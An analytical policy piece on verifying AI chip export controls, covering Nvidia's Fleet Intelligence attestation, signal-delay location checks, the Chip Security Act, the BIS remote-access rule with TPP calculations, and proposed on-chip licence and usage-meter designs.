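An inventory of chips goes out of date when somebody moves them. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying chips in other countries and shipping them to China. Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service from Nvidia, can provide some evidence of which GPUs a data centre still has and where they are. Nvidia designed it to help operators look after their machines, but now also presents it as a tool for enforcing export controls.

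### How the service checks a GPU

Nvidia describes a process with five steps:

1. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent is read-only, so it collects data without changing the server's settings. Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can see what it sends.
2. The agent reads the temperature, power use, activity and errors of each GPU and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service.
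3. The agent also asks the GPU for its measurements. The GPU signs them with a key that traces back to Nvidia's root of trust.
4. The signed evidence goes to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares it with the reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds each version of the VBIOS.
5. The attestation service returns a pass or a fail, which appears on the customer's dashboard. The check runs once a day or on demand.

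The GPU signs its measurements, but Nvidia mentions no signature on the temperature, power and activity data. An operator could modify the agent to report that a GPU was idle while it was training a model. Passing the check is therefore good evidence that a genuine chip with approved firmware responded, but the activity data is much weaker evidence of what the chip was doing.

If someone removes the agent, the daily results stop, so a regulator does not need separate proof that the agent is present. A usage meter, by contrast, can be missing from a chip without anyone noticing.

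### Confidential mode, MIG and older chips

When an operator turns off confidential mode on an H100, a regulator loses most of its evidence. Fleet Intelligence removes this problem on newer chips. According to *RPM Installation*, Nvidia's setup guide for the agent, attestation works on Blackwell and later GPUs and "applies to non-CC mode systems", meaning those with confidential computing off. Operators can therefore provide signed evidence without the slowdown of confidential mode.

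The wording suggests that Fleet Intelligence does not attest GPUs in confidential mode. Tenants of those GPUs can use Nvidia's other verification tools, so a regulator would have to combine the results from those tools with the results from Fleet Intelligence.

Neither the guide nor Nvidia's description of the service mentions MIG. The service may well work on a chip divided with MIG, because MIG's known conflict is with confidential mode, which this kind of attestation does not need. A regulator should still ask Nvidia to confirm this. If it does work, location is much easier to check than usage on a divided chip, because all the instances are in the same place and one reply from the chip covers every tenant.

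Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper GPUs but not attest them, so for an H100 the regulator must rely on what the agent reports. This is a serious gap because smugglers have dealt in older chips. C4ADS, a nonprofit, examined trade between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of A100s, H100s and other GPUs moving through Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

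Researchers have already demonstrated location checks on H100s, according to Transformer's September 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so the H100's hardware does not seem to be the obstacle.

### Location from signal delay

Nvidia's description of Fleet Intelligence explains how customers can group GPUs by site, but not how the service confirms where a site is. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* quoted an Nvidia official as saying that the software would estimate location from delays in communication with servers that Nvidia runs.

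In this method, a server at a known place, called a landmark server, times how long the chip takes to return a signed nonce. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply takes t milliseconds, then:

maximum distance = 200 km × t / 2

Dividing by two accounts for the journey in both directions. A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore means the chip is within 100 km of the server.

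The calculated distance is a maximum because cable detours, queues in network equipment and the time the chip needs to sign can all delay the reply. A chip in the same building as the server might also take 1 millisecond to answer, so the verifier learns only that the chip is somewhere inside a circle around the server. With several landmark servers, the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

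Suppose a GPU is meant to be in Singapore, where there is a landmark server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a signal would take at least 26 milliseconds to get there and back over fibre. A reply after 1 millisecond would rule out Shenzhen, but a delay of 30 milliseconds could be due to either distance or a congested network in Singapore. The verifier would have to try again, and send an inspector if the replies stayed slow.

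Small delays matter near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the nearest part of China. A 1-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would rule out China, but a 2-millisecond reply would not, because its circle has a radius of 200 km. A sophisticated smuggler could also use a radio link, which carries signals through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. To allow for that, the verifier would have to widen the 1-millisecond circle to 150 km, which reaches into China.

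The time the chip takes to sign can cause a larger error. A signing time of 5 milliseconds adds 500 km to the radius. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but would then need to be sure that nobody could make the chip sign faster.

These limits are acceptable for export controls, which usually depend on which country a chip is in. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that signal delay is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. GPS signals are also too weak to get through data centre walls, according to Transformer.

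Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that smugglers could easily route location pings through proxies. A proxy in Singapore could forward the server's nonce to a chip in Shenzhen, but the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back, so the proxy could only make the chip look further away. To answer without that delay, the proxy would need the chip's secret key.

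Someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract that key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* therefore proposes recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but distinguishing among hundreds of thousands of GPUs of the same model would be much harder.

### Who runs the agent on a rented GPU

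The agent has to run on a machine that can query the GPU through Nvidia's driver. If the operator rents out containers on its own server, it controls the driver and can run the agent itself. In a passthrough rental, the driver is in the tenant's virtual machine. An agent on the host could not query the GPU, so the tenant would have to install the agent in the virtual machine.

Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence to cloud tenants as well as to owners and operators, but does not say who should run it under passthrough. An operator with a legal duty to report could put the agent in its standard virtual machine and require tenants to run it as a condition of the rental. A tenant with administrator rights could still stop the agent. Honest tenants might also object, because the agent would send Nvidia data on how heavily they used the GPU. A smaller program that only returned the chip's signed reply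 would be easier for them to accept.

The operator could instead check each GPU between rentals, when it has the whole chip back. This would work well for rentals of a few hours, but a year-long reservation would leave a year between checks.

### Gaps between daily checks

A daily check is often enough to detect smuggling. A stolen or resold GPU is useful to its new owner only if it stays in the new place for months, and it would miss many checks in that time.

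Firmware can change much faster. As on the H100, an operator could load an older release that lacks a required meter soon after one check, then restore the approved release before the next. If the older release ran for 22.5 hours a day, a check at a random time would have about a 94% chance of happening while it was running. The operator could still delay its answer until it had restored the approved release, so the regulator would also need to set a short time limit for answering.

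A regulator would also need a rule for missed checks, because GPUs miss them for ordinary reasons such as repairs and network faults. If 0.5% of 100,000 GPUs failed to report on a typical day, there would be 500 cases to follow up. Waiting for seven missed days in a row would remove most of the false alarms, but a smuggler would then have a week before anyone investigated.

Chips that have never reported are a bigger problem. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that checks based on signal delay reveal little during shipping and storage, before anyone has switched the chips on. Much of the smuggling happens then. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor typically imports the GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabels them and ships them to China. These GPUs have never had a check to miss, so Nvidia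 or the regulator would need to set a deadline for each exported chip's first report and investigate any chip that missed it.

### Nvidia's requirement for overseas clouds

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The requirement applies to neoclouds, which specialise in AI computing. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool will verify which chips these companies have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

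That is a large number for a service that became generally available only in May, but Nvidia's own cloud fleet alone has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalties. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave neither a starting date nor the exact method of checking location.

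Nvidia has some commercial power over these customers. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. A neocloud that plans to keep buying from Nvidia therefore has a strong reason to comply, unlike a shell company that plans to disappear after one purchase.

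The requirement would also not cover buyers outside the cloud industry. For example, C4ADS found that some restricted chips had moved through research initiatives. Requiring every foreign buyer to enrol would close this gap, though small buyers might need help with the software.

Customers can download reports from Fleet Intelligence and could edit them before handing them to the Commerce Department. Commerce should therefore get the results directly from Nvidia or check the GPUs' signed evidence itself.

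Even then, Commerce would rely on the verdict of a company that profits from those sales. Tom's Hardware reports that US and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs. Investigators need evidence they can check themselves, even if that count is correct.

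### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would replace Nvidia's voluntary programme with a legal duty. Members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. The bill would require a security mechanism for exported chips, make chip makers report credible information about diversion, and have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

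Commerce could choose among facility inspections, company attestations and location pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). "Company attestations" here appears to mean statements by a company, which are much weaker evidence than a signed report from a chip.

The 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to act. The committee's version allows up to a year after the bill becomes law and requires the mechanism to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. This wording favours tools that already exist, so Fleet Intelligence is an obvious candidate.

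Rehman, who has no legal training, criticises the committee's version for allowing "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, because an operator that had sold its GPUs could borrow others before a scheduled visit. But an inspector could catch the operator by asking each GPU to sign a nonce, because the borrowed GPUs would have different identity keys.

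The bill will probably become law now that it has been cleared to join the annual defence package. Eastland notes that Congress has passed that package every year for half a century. As of early December, neither chamber had voted on the final package.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before legislating.

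Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures. Newsroom America quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster added that the representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

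Foster supports the bill and his account is second-hand, but other evidence fits it. In May 2025 Foster, a physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Some critics had argued that the deadline was unrealistic because major chip design changes take two or three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied in Transformer that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers further weakens the industry's case.

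The association still has a reasonable point about testing. Fleet Intelligence has worked for customers who mostly wanted it, but a smuggler would try to defeat it. The law would also apply to other companies' chips, which may lack the attestation that Nvidia has built into Blackwell. These are good reasons to test the mechanism against such attempts and to give smaller chip makers more time, but they do not show that Nvidia would be unable to comply.

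### China's concern about backdoors

China's objection is about trust. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips.

Nvidia denied that its products had backdoors for remote access or control. It said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to the Taipei Times (2025). That week a senior White House official confirmed that the government was discussing changes to chips or software for better location tracking.

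Supporters of the bill reply that tracking does not require a backdoor. For a location check, the chip only has to sign a nonce and return it, which gives the server no control over the chip. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids backdoors like the one the US government put in the Clipper Chip, an encryption device from the 1990s. Fleet Intelligence is also easier to inspect than a secret function would be, because the agent's code is public.

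This addresses concerns about remote control better than concerns about surveillance. The agent regularly sends an American company data about a customer's hardware and how heavily it is used, which a foreign government could reasonably consider sensitive. Fears of remote disabling also have some basis in American proposals, since Foster's original 2025 plan included chips that would not start without a licence. Congress could reassure foreign buyers by limiting the required data to the chip's identity and reply time.

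Nvidia has a commercial reason to care about such fears, because some buyers who distrust tracked chips may choose Huawei or another Chinese supplier. The risk is greatest where buyers have a good alternative, but Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale.

### The cost of pings and inspections

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compared the costs and benefits of location pings and physical inspections. It found that pings were more cost-effective and concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a few inspections.

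Earlier estimates from IAPS suggest why. It put the cost of the necessary firmware update at under $1 million. It also expected the system to need between 100 and 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each:

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

This is a small sum for an industry in which a single smuggling case can involve chips worth more than $100 million. The demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud, so the real cost might be even lower. But these figures exclude the cost of staff to investigate missed checks and slow replies.

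Pings can check every working GPU each day, while inspectors can visit only a few sites. Inspectors are still needed for GPUs that are in storage, have stopped replying or are too old for attestation. They can also look for signs that someone has opened a chip to extract its key. Pings would help the Commerce Department send its small enforcement staff to the most suspicious sites.

Hoefer argues that most of the burden would fall on law-abiding companies, while sophisticated smugglers would find ways around the system. For a neocloud that already runs Fleet Intelligence, the extra work should be modest, since Nvidia provides the software free. Smugglers would have to keep their chips off the system. They could do this, but investigators would know from the missing reports which sales to examine.

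His objection about what location means is harder to answer. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A ping or an inspector's count of the chips would give the same result in both cases. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on remote access deals with that problem separately, by restricting who may use the chips.

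## The US limit on remote access: counting one customer's computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had advised in 2009 that selling computing power over a network fell outside those controls. It repeated the advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, as data centres there began selling computing time to China.

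BIS issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to close this route. It took effect on 19 November, but BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. Licensing, which used to depend mainly on where a chip went and who bought it, can now also depend on how much computing an operator provides to certain customers. That amount is much harder to check from outside.

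### Who needs a licence

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips, or servers containing them, are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than a set amount of computing. The limit is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter also counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre.

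The requirement applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and it continues after the chips are sold. If an operator later starts giving restricted companies more computing than the limit allows, for example because one customer rents more GPUs, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips and to American companies' foreign data centres.

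The limit applies to a customer's total access across "linked data centres", which are sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Operators therefore cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

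Exporters must get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead. The checks also extend to customers' customers. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule covers a data centre that rents to an unrestricted company which trains AI models for a restricted one.

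The rule excludes computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. Attestation could help directly with this part of the rule, because a regulator can use a program's measurement to check that a server started the recommendation software and nothing else. The regulator would still need to know about the customer's other servers.

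Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and warns that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose, but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12,000,000 limit.

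BIS also announced that a control from 2023 already covered some remote access. It reads that control as applying when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the total computing. Such a company can therefore stay under the new limit and still fall under the 2023 control. For example, if it rents 700 of a data centre's 1,200 H100s, it has about 11.1 million TPP but 58% of the computing.

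The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. Congress has not passed that bill. A court could narrow the rule, but companies have to follow it in the meantime.

### From chip speed to 758 H100s

TPP combines how many calculations a chip can do per second with the length of the numbers it uses:

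TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, so the formula counts it as two operations. Chip makers usually count it the same way. The H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations a second (teraflops) on 8-bit numbers. This is its "dense" speed, which excludes a shortcut for skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore:

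1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group, so the number of H100s needed to reach the limit is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A restricted company can rent at most 757 H100s, or about 95 servers with eight GPUs each, without taking the data centre over the limit. The number is smaller for newer chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s would exceed the limit, as would five racks of 72 B200s. The AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier framework that BIS never enforced, would have allowed a customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice this limit.

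TPP measures speed rather than work done, so a customer with 757 H100s stays below the limit whether it uses them all year or leaves them idle. A usage meter on the chip would therefore not be enough to determine whether the operator needs a licence, because it would show how much work the chips had done but not how many the customer could use.

### A customer with whole and divided GPUs

Suppose a restricted company rents 400 whole H100s from a cloud company in Malaysia. It also rents 2,800 small instances, each one-seventh of an H100 divided with MIG. The whole GPUs come to:

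400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800

This is just over half the limit. If each instance counts as one-seventh of a chip, the 2,800 instances are equivalent to another 400 H100s:

2,800 / 7 × 15,832 = 6,332,800

The total is then 12,665,600, and the cloud company needs a licence.

Counting the instances proportionally is an assumption. The rule's definition adds up the TPP of integrated circuits, which are whole chips, and law firms' guides to the rule describe no method for counting part of one. The answer could change completely depending on the method:

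| How the instances count | TPP from instances | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 6.3 million |
| One-seventh of a chip each | 6.3 million | 12.7 million |
| Every chip the customer uses counts in full, with seven of its instances on each | 6.3 million | 12.7 million |
| Every chip the customer uses counts in full, with one of its instances on each | 44.3 million | 50.7 million |

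Ignoring the instances would let a customer rent thousands of them without any counting toward the limit. Counting every chip in full could overstate the customer's computing. A customer renting 2,000 instances would have a proportional total of 10.9 million, which is under the limit, but a full count of 38 million if the operator happened to place each instance on a different chip. The customer might not know where its instances were. Proportional counting seems the most sensible method, and BIS could add it to the final rule in one sentence.

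Instances are also less useful than whole GPUs for the large training runs that worry BIS, because MIG limits direct communication between instances. But BIS also wants to limit the running of advanced models, and many instances can serve a lot of users. Proportional counting is therefore reasonable, even though 2,800 instances are less capable than 400 whole chips.

The rule is also unclear about whether the limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them together, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If one restricted company rented the 400 whole GPUs and an unrelated one rented the instances, each would have 6.3 million TPP, but the data centre would provide 12.7 million in total. Morrison Foerster considers the limit and the method of adding up computing key subjects for industry comments.

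A combined total would be safer for BIS, because a company could not get around it by renting through several restricted subsidiaries. It would also be harsher on operators. A cloud company with 50 small Chinese customers could need a licence even if none of them could train a large model. With separate totals, the operator would have to work out which customers belong to the same group.

### What attestation can contribute

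Attestation can supply only some of the facts that this calculation needs.

| Fact | Can attestation supply it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip answered | Yes | Maker's records, which also show its model and TPP |
| Which firmware it runs | Yes | None needed |
| How many chips the data centre has | Only those that answer | Sales records and inspections |
| How the operator divided a chip and allotted the instances | No | Operator's scheduling records |
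| Who the customer is | No | Contracts and payments |
| Who owns or controls the customer | No | Company registers and investigations |
| Whom the customer works for | No | Customer's contracts with its own customers |
| Whether data centres share their work | No | Network records and inspections |

A regulator can use each chip's identity to check an operator's list of hardware. If the Malaysian company says it has 1,200 H100s, each should be able to sign a nonce with a different key. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects similar evidence from newer GPUs. Exporters' records can help too. WilmerHale reports that suppliers have to send BIS detailed product information every month for chips going to American-owned companies in Malaysia and four other countries that BIS considers risky.

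The chip cannot identify the customer because nothing in its hardware or firmware depends on the rental contract. An honest customer could voluntarily identify itself by having its confidential virtual machine put the hash of a company certificate into the CPU's attestation report, which would show that software using that certificate was running on the machine. This would help customers that want to prove they are unrestricted, but a restricted company could still rent through a front company and use the front company's certificate.

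Suppose a newly formed company in Singapore rents 800 H100s, or about 12.7 million TPP. Its directors and shareholders are all local, but its only business is training a model for a firm in Shenzhen. The rule covers this arrangement. The attestation reports would be identical if the model were for a Singaporean bank, so BIS would have to find the link to Shenzhen by examining contracts and payments.

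Checking how instances are allotted to customers is a more technical problem. Nvidia could in principle make a divided chip sign a list of its instances, and the regulator could then check their sizes. But the operator decides which customer gets each instance and records this in its own scheduling and billing systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that companies will have to devise a reliable way to measure TPP across all their customers. An operator could run its allotment software in a TEE and have it write to a tamper-evident log. This would stop staff from editing old entries without detection, but not from entering a false customer name.

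### The second virtual machine

Even a perfect list of customers would omit any work the operator did not declare. Gloria Z calls this the "gaping hole" in using attested virtual machines to monitor a data centre. A report on one virtual machine contains no evidence about a second one the operator runs beside it.

On a server in Nvidia's confidential mode, each GPU is assigned to one virtual machine at a time. A second virtual machine would need either a GPU that the operator left off its list or time on a listed GPU between two checks. Requiring a report from every GPU in an independent inventory would catch the omitted GPU, but it would catch use between checks only if the reports also showed that nobody had reset the GPU since the last check. On a divided or time-sliced GPU, the second virtual machine could run at the same time as the first.

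In the earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, just 1% of the capacity, if hidden, would reach the proposed treaty's strict limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and describes it as a rough calculation. It assumes that the GPUs always run at full speed, which training programs do not achieve in practice. At 40% of full speed, the run would take about 289 days. This gives inspectors more time, but an operator could cut the run back to about 116 days by hiding 2.5% of the capacity.

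The same figures show how accurate the accounting has to be. To reach 10²⁴ operations within a year, an operator would need about 32 GPUs running at full speed, or four ordinary servers. This is 0.3% of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs and 0.03% of one with 100,000. The inspectors' task gets harder as data centres grow, because the permitted error becomes a smaller share of the total.

The remote-access rule is less demanding in this respect. An operator would have to hide 7.6% of a data centre with 10,000 H100s to conceal 758 of them. But a customer that had openly rented 700 would need only 58 more, or 0.6% of the data centre, to exceed the limit. BIS might accept that error, since 758 GPUs are not much more dangerous than 700. The TPP limit would be a poor substitute for the treaty's limit, though, because 757 GPUs running at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would complete 10²⁴ operations in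 about 15 days without the operator needing a licence.

### Cross-checks from outside the chip

Gloria Z proposes four sources of evidence that could reveal undeclared work: power meters, network meters, surprise tests of a GPU's memory and repeated computation.

A GPU uses much more electricity when it is busy, and training and inference produce different patterns of power use. A meter for the whole building would be too crude to find a hidden 1%, because ordinary changes in demand could be larger than that. Meters on each server would be much better, because an inspector could then investigate any server that the operator had declared idle but that was drawing nearly full power.

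Power use is weaker evidence when a server has a legitimate reason to be busy. If an operator declares that a server is answering users' questions and adds some secret work, total power may stay within the normal range. Gloria Z is unsure how finely these measurements can distinguish workloads. The inspectors would also need to install and seal their own meters, since the operator could alter readings from its own meters.

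**Network traffic.** Training across several servers requires them to exchange large amounts of data frequently, while serving a model to users requires much less. An inspector could detect the difference from the volume and timing of the traffic, even if the operator encrypted it. The 100 hidden GPUs in the example would occupy 13 servers at eight per server, so a single training run on all of them would probably be visible.

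A job that fits inside one server would produce little traffic outside it. To restrict larger jobs, a regulator could also limit the traffic physically. Gloria Z mentions that a cable cannot carry more data than its bandwidth allows, whatever software the operator runs. Slow cables between groups of servers could therefore make a large training run impractical while leaving enough capacity for a chat service. This would suit a data centre that only runs finished models, but few operators would want to give up the ability to train on the same hardware.

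A memory challenge is a surprise calculation that uses the declared model's weights. A GPU without those weights in its memory answers late, so an answer that arrives on time is good evidence that the operator hasn't swapped one large model for another. But it doesn't show what the processors are doing the rest of the time. If the declared model takes up 60 GB of a GPU's 80 GB, the operator could leave it there, run a secret job in the remaining 20 GB and still pass. The inspector could fill the spare memory with random data and test for that as well, but a legitimate service needs some of the space for its users' requests. Frequent challenges would also slow the service down.

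**Repeated computation.** The operator might hide work by overstating how much computing its declared jobs used. For example, it could declare 1,000 GPU-hours for a job that took 900 and use the other 100 secretly. To detect this, an auditor picks declared jobs at random and runs them again. Gloria Z suggests running them in a separate confidential virtual machine, so that the auditor can check the results without seeing the customer's data or model.

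The auditor also needs to know that the operator did not invent the records after learning which jobs the auditor had picked. In one design that Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the operator commits to it in advance, for example with the root of a Merkle tree. The auditor then chooses packets at random, and for each one the operator must prove that it was part of the commitment and reproduce the declared result.

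Random selection works well against a few large lies. If 1% of declared jobs are fake and the auditor repeats 300, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Repeating jobs works less well if the operator exaggerates every job by 1%. Running times vary for innocent reasons, such as a busy network, so the auditor could not treat a 1% difference as evidence of cheating. Repeating jobs also cannot find work that the operator never declared, unless the auditor knows the data centre's total capacity and can account for the capacity that declared jobs did not use.

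The methods are therefore much stronger together. Suppose an operator declares that its GPUs work 85% of the time and sit idle for the other 15%, but uses 1% for secret training. Rerunning some of the declared jobs would test the 85% figure, and power meters on each server would test whether the supposedly idle GPUs were idle. If the operator moved the secret job to busy servers, it would have to overstate the declared work there and keep the network traffic and memory challenges consistent with the false account. Gloria Z still lists complete accounting among the problems that have no settled design.

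These methods would help less with the remote-access rule than with a treaty. An operator can rent out a GPU openly, declare all its work and enter the wrong company as the customer. Power use and network volume would stay the same, and rerunning a job would give the declared result. To detect that kind of evasion, BIS would do better to compare the operator's allotment records with its bank records, because somebody has to pay for the GPUs.

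## Proposed on-chip licences, usage meters and guarantee processors

Inspectors have to rely on power meters and bank records because today's AI chips do not limit or count their own work in a way an outsider can trust. Researchers have proposed three designs that would change this. One adapts the performance counters already in GPUs, another spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip, and a third puts a separate processor between the chip and the rest of the data centre.

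On-chip licences, usage meters and guarantee processors all act on the whole chip, whichever tenant is using it. An undeclared second virtual machine would draw on the same allowance as a declared one, so failing to declare it would not hide its work. The designs are much less useful for identifying which tenant did the work.

### Turning existing counters into a licence check

According to Ansari, the H100 already measures arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power use and the data that crosses NVLink and PCIe. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed adding logic that compares such measurements with a maximum set by a licence. O'Gara and colleagues divide the design into a licence, a meter and a throttle, which slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The throttle could restrict only one function, such as transfers to memory.

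The work a licence limits depends on what the meter counts. Heavy NVLink traffic suggests a job spread over several GPUs, while clock cycles or energy use show only how much the chip was used. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on its processors, so on-chip licensing has a commercial precedent.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version that might need only a firmware update. It counts clock cycles, which every AI chip can track. Each licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains a number of cycles, the identity of one chip and a licence number. The chip uses it as follows:

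1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its own storage for an unused licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature and the chip's identity, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the licence number in protected memory and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

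Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an H100, it would last:

10¹⁵ / (1.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 556,000 seconds ≈ 6.4 days

Any remaining allowance disappears when the chip loses power. To keep it, the chip would need rewritable memory that an attacker could not restore to an earlier, larger figure. Losing the allowance matters little to a company that runs its chips continuously, but it could matter much more on a rented chip. If a new tenant arrives every day and each handover clears the meter, the operator will need a new licence every day and waste most of each one.

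Frequent licences also use up protected memory. Petrie suggests recording used licences in fuses, which nobody can reset, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip had 200 and used one for each licence, daily handovers would use them all in under seven months. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a permission request each time it starts, with random data included so that an old reply would not work. This would probably suit a cloud company better, since its servers usually have a reliable network connection.

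The operator must also be unable to reinstall older firmware that lacks the licence check. Petrie relies on rollback protection, which keeps a minimum version number in secure memory and only lets that number increase. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 lists this feature. But someone has to raise the number after the update, and the standard H100 check can pass an old release if it is genuine. The attestation report would therefore have to include the minimum version as well as the current one. It should also include the number of the last licence used, because an operator could otherwise save licences to use after the regulator stopped issuing them.

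Ansari considers adapted counters the weakest of the three designs against a determined operator, because chip makers built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if their readings differ. On a shared chip, however, one tenant's tampering would stop every tenant's work.

### Thousands of licence checks on one chip

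*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that moves the licence check from firmware into the circuits. The design has thousands of "security blocks", each of which controls a small but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random nonce, and the chip's owner sends it to the licensing authority, which signs a licence for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry, then adds to its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation it permits, and at zero it stops the logic it controls.

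A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. The H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most:

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, whereas attackers normally need to find only one weakness. The common tools for editing circuits with an ion beam are too coarse for the newest chips, and each chip would need thousands of edits. Petrie aims to prevent the unlicensed use of 10,000 or more chips, so an attacker who unlocked a handful would not defeat that aim. Ansari's main criticism is that the blocks are exposed across the surface of the chip, with no protective enclosure.

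Reusing old licences should be practically impossible. If 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips received two licences a day for five years, the authority would issue about 3.65 × 10¹³ licences. There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

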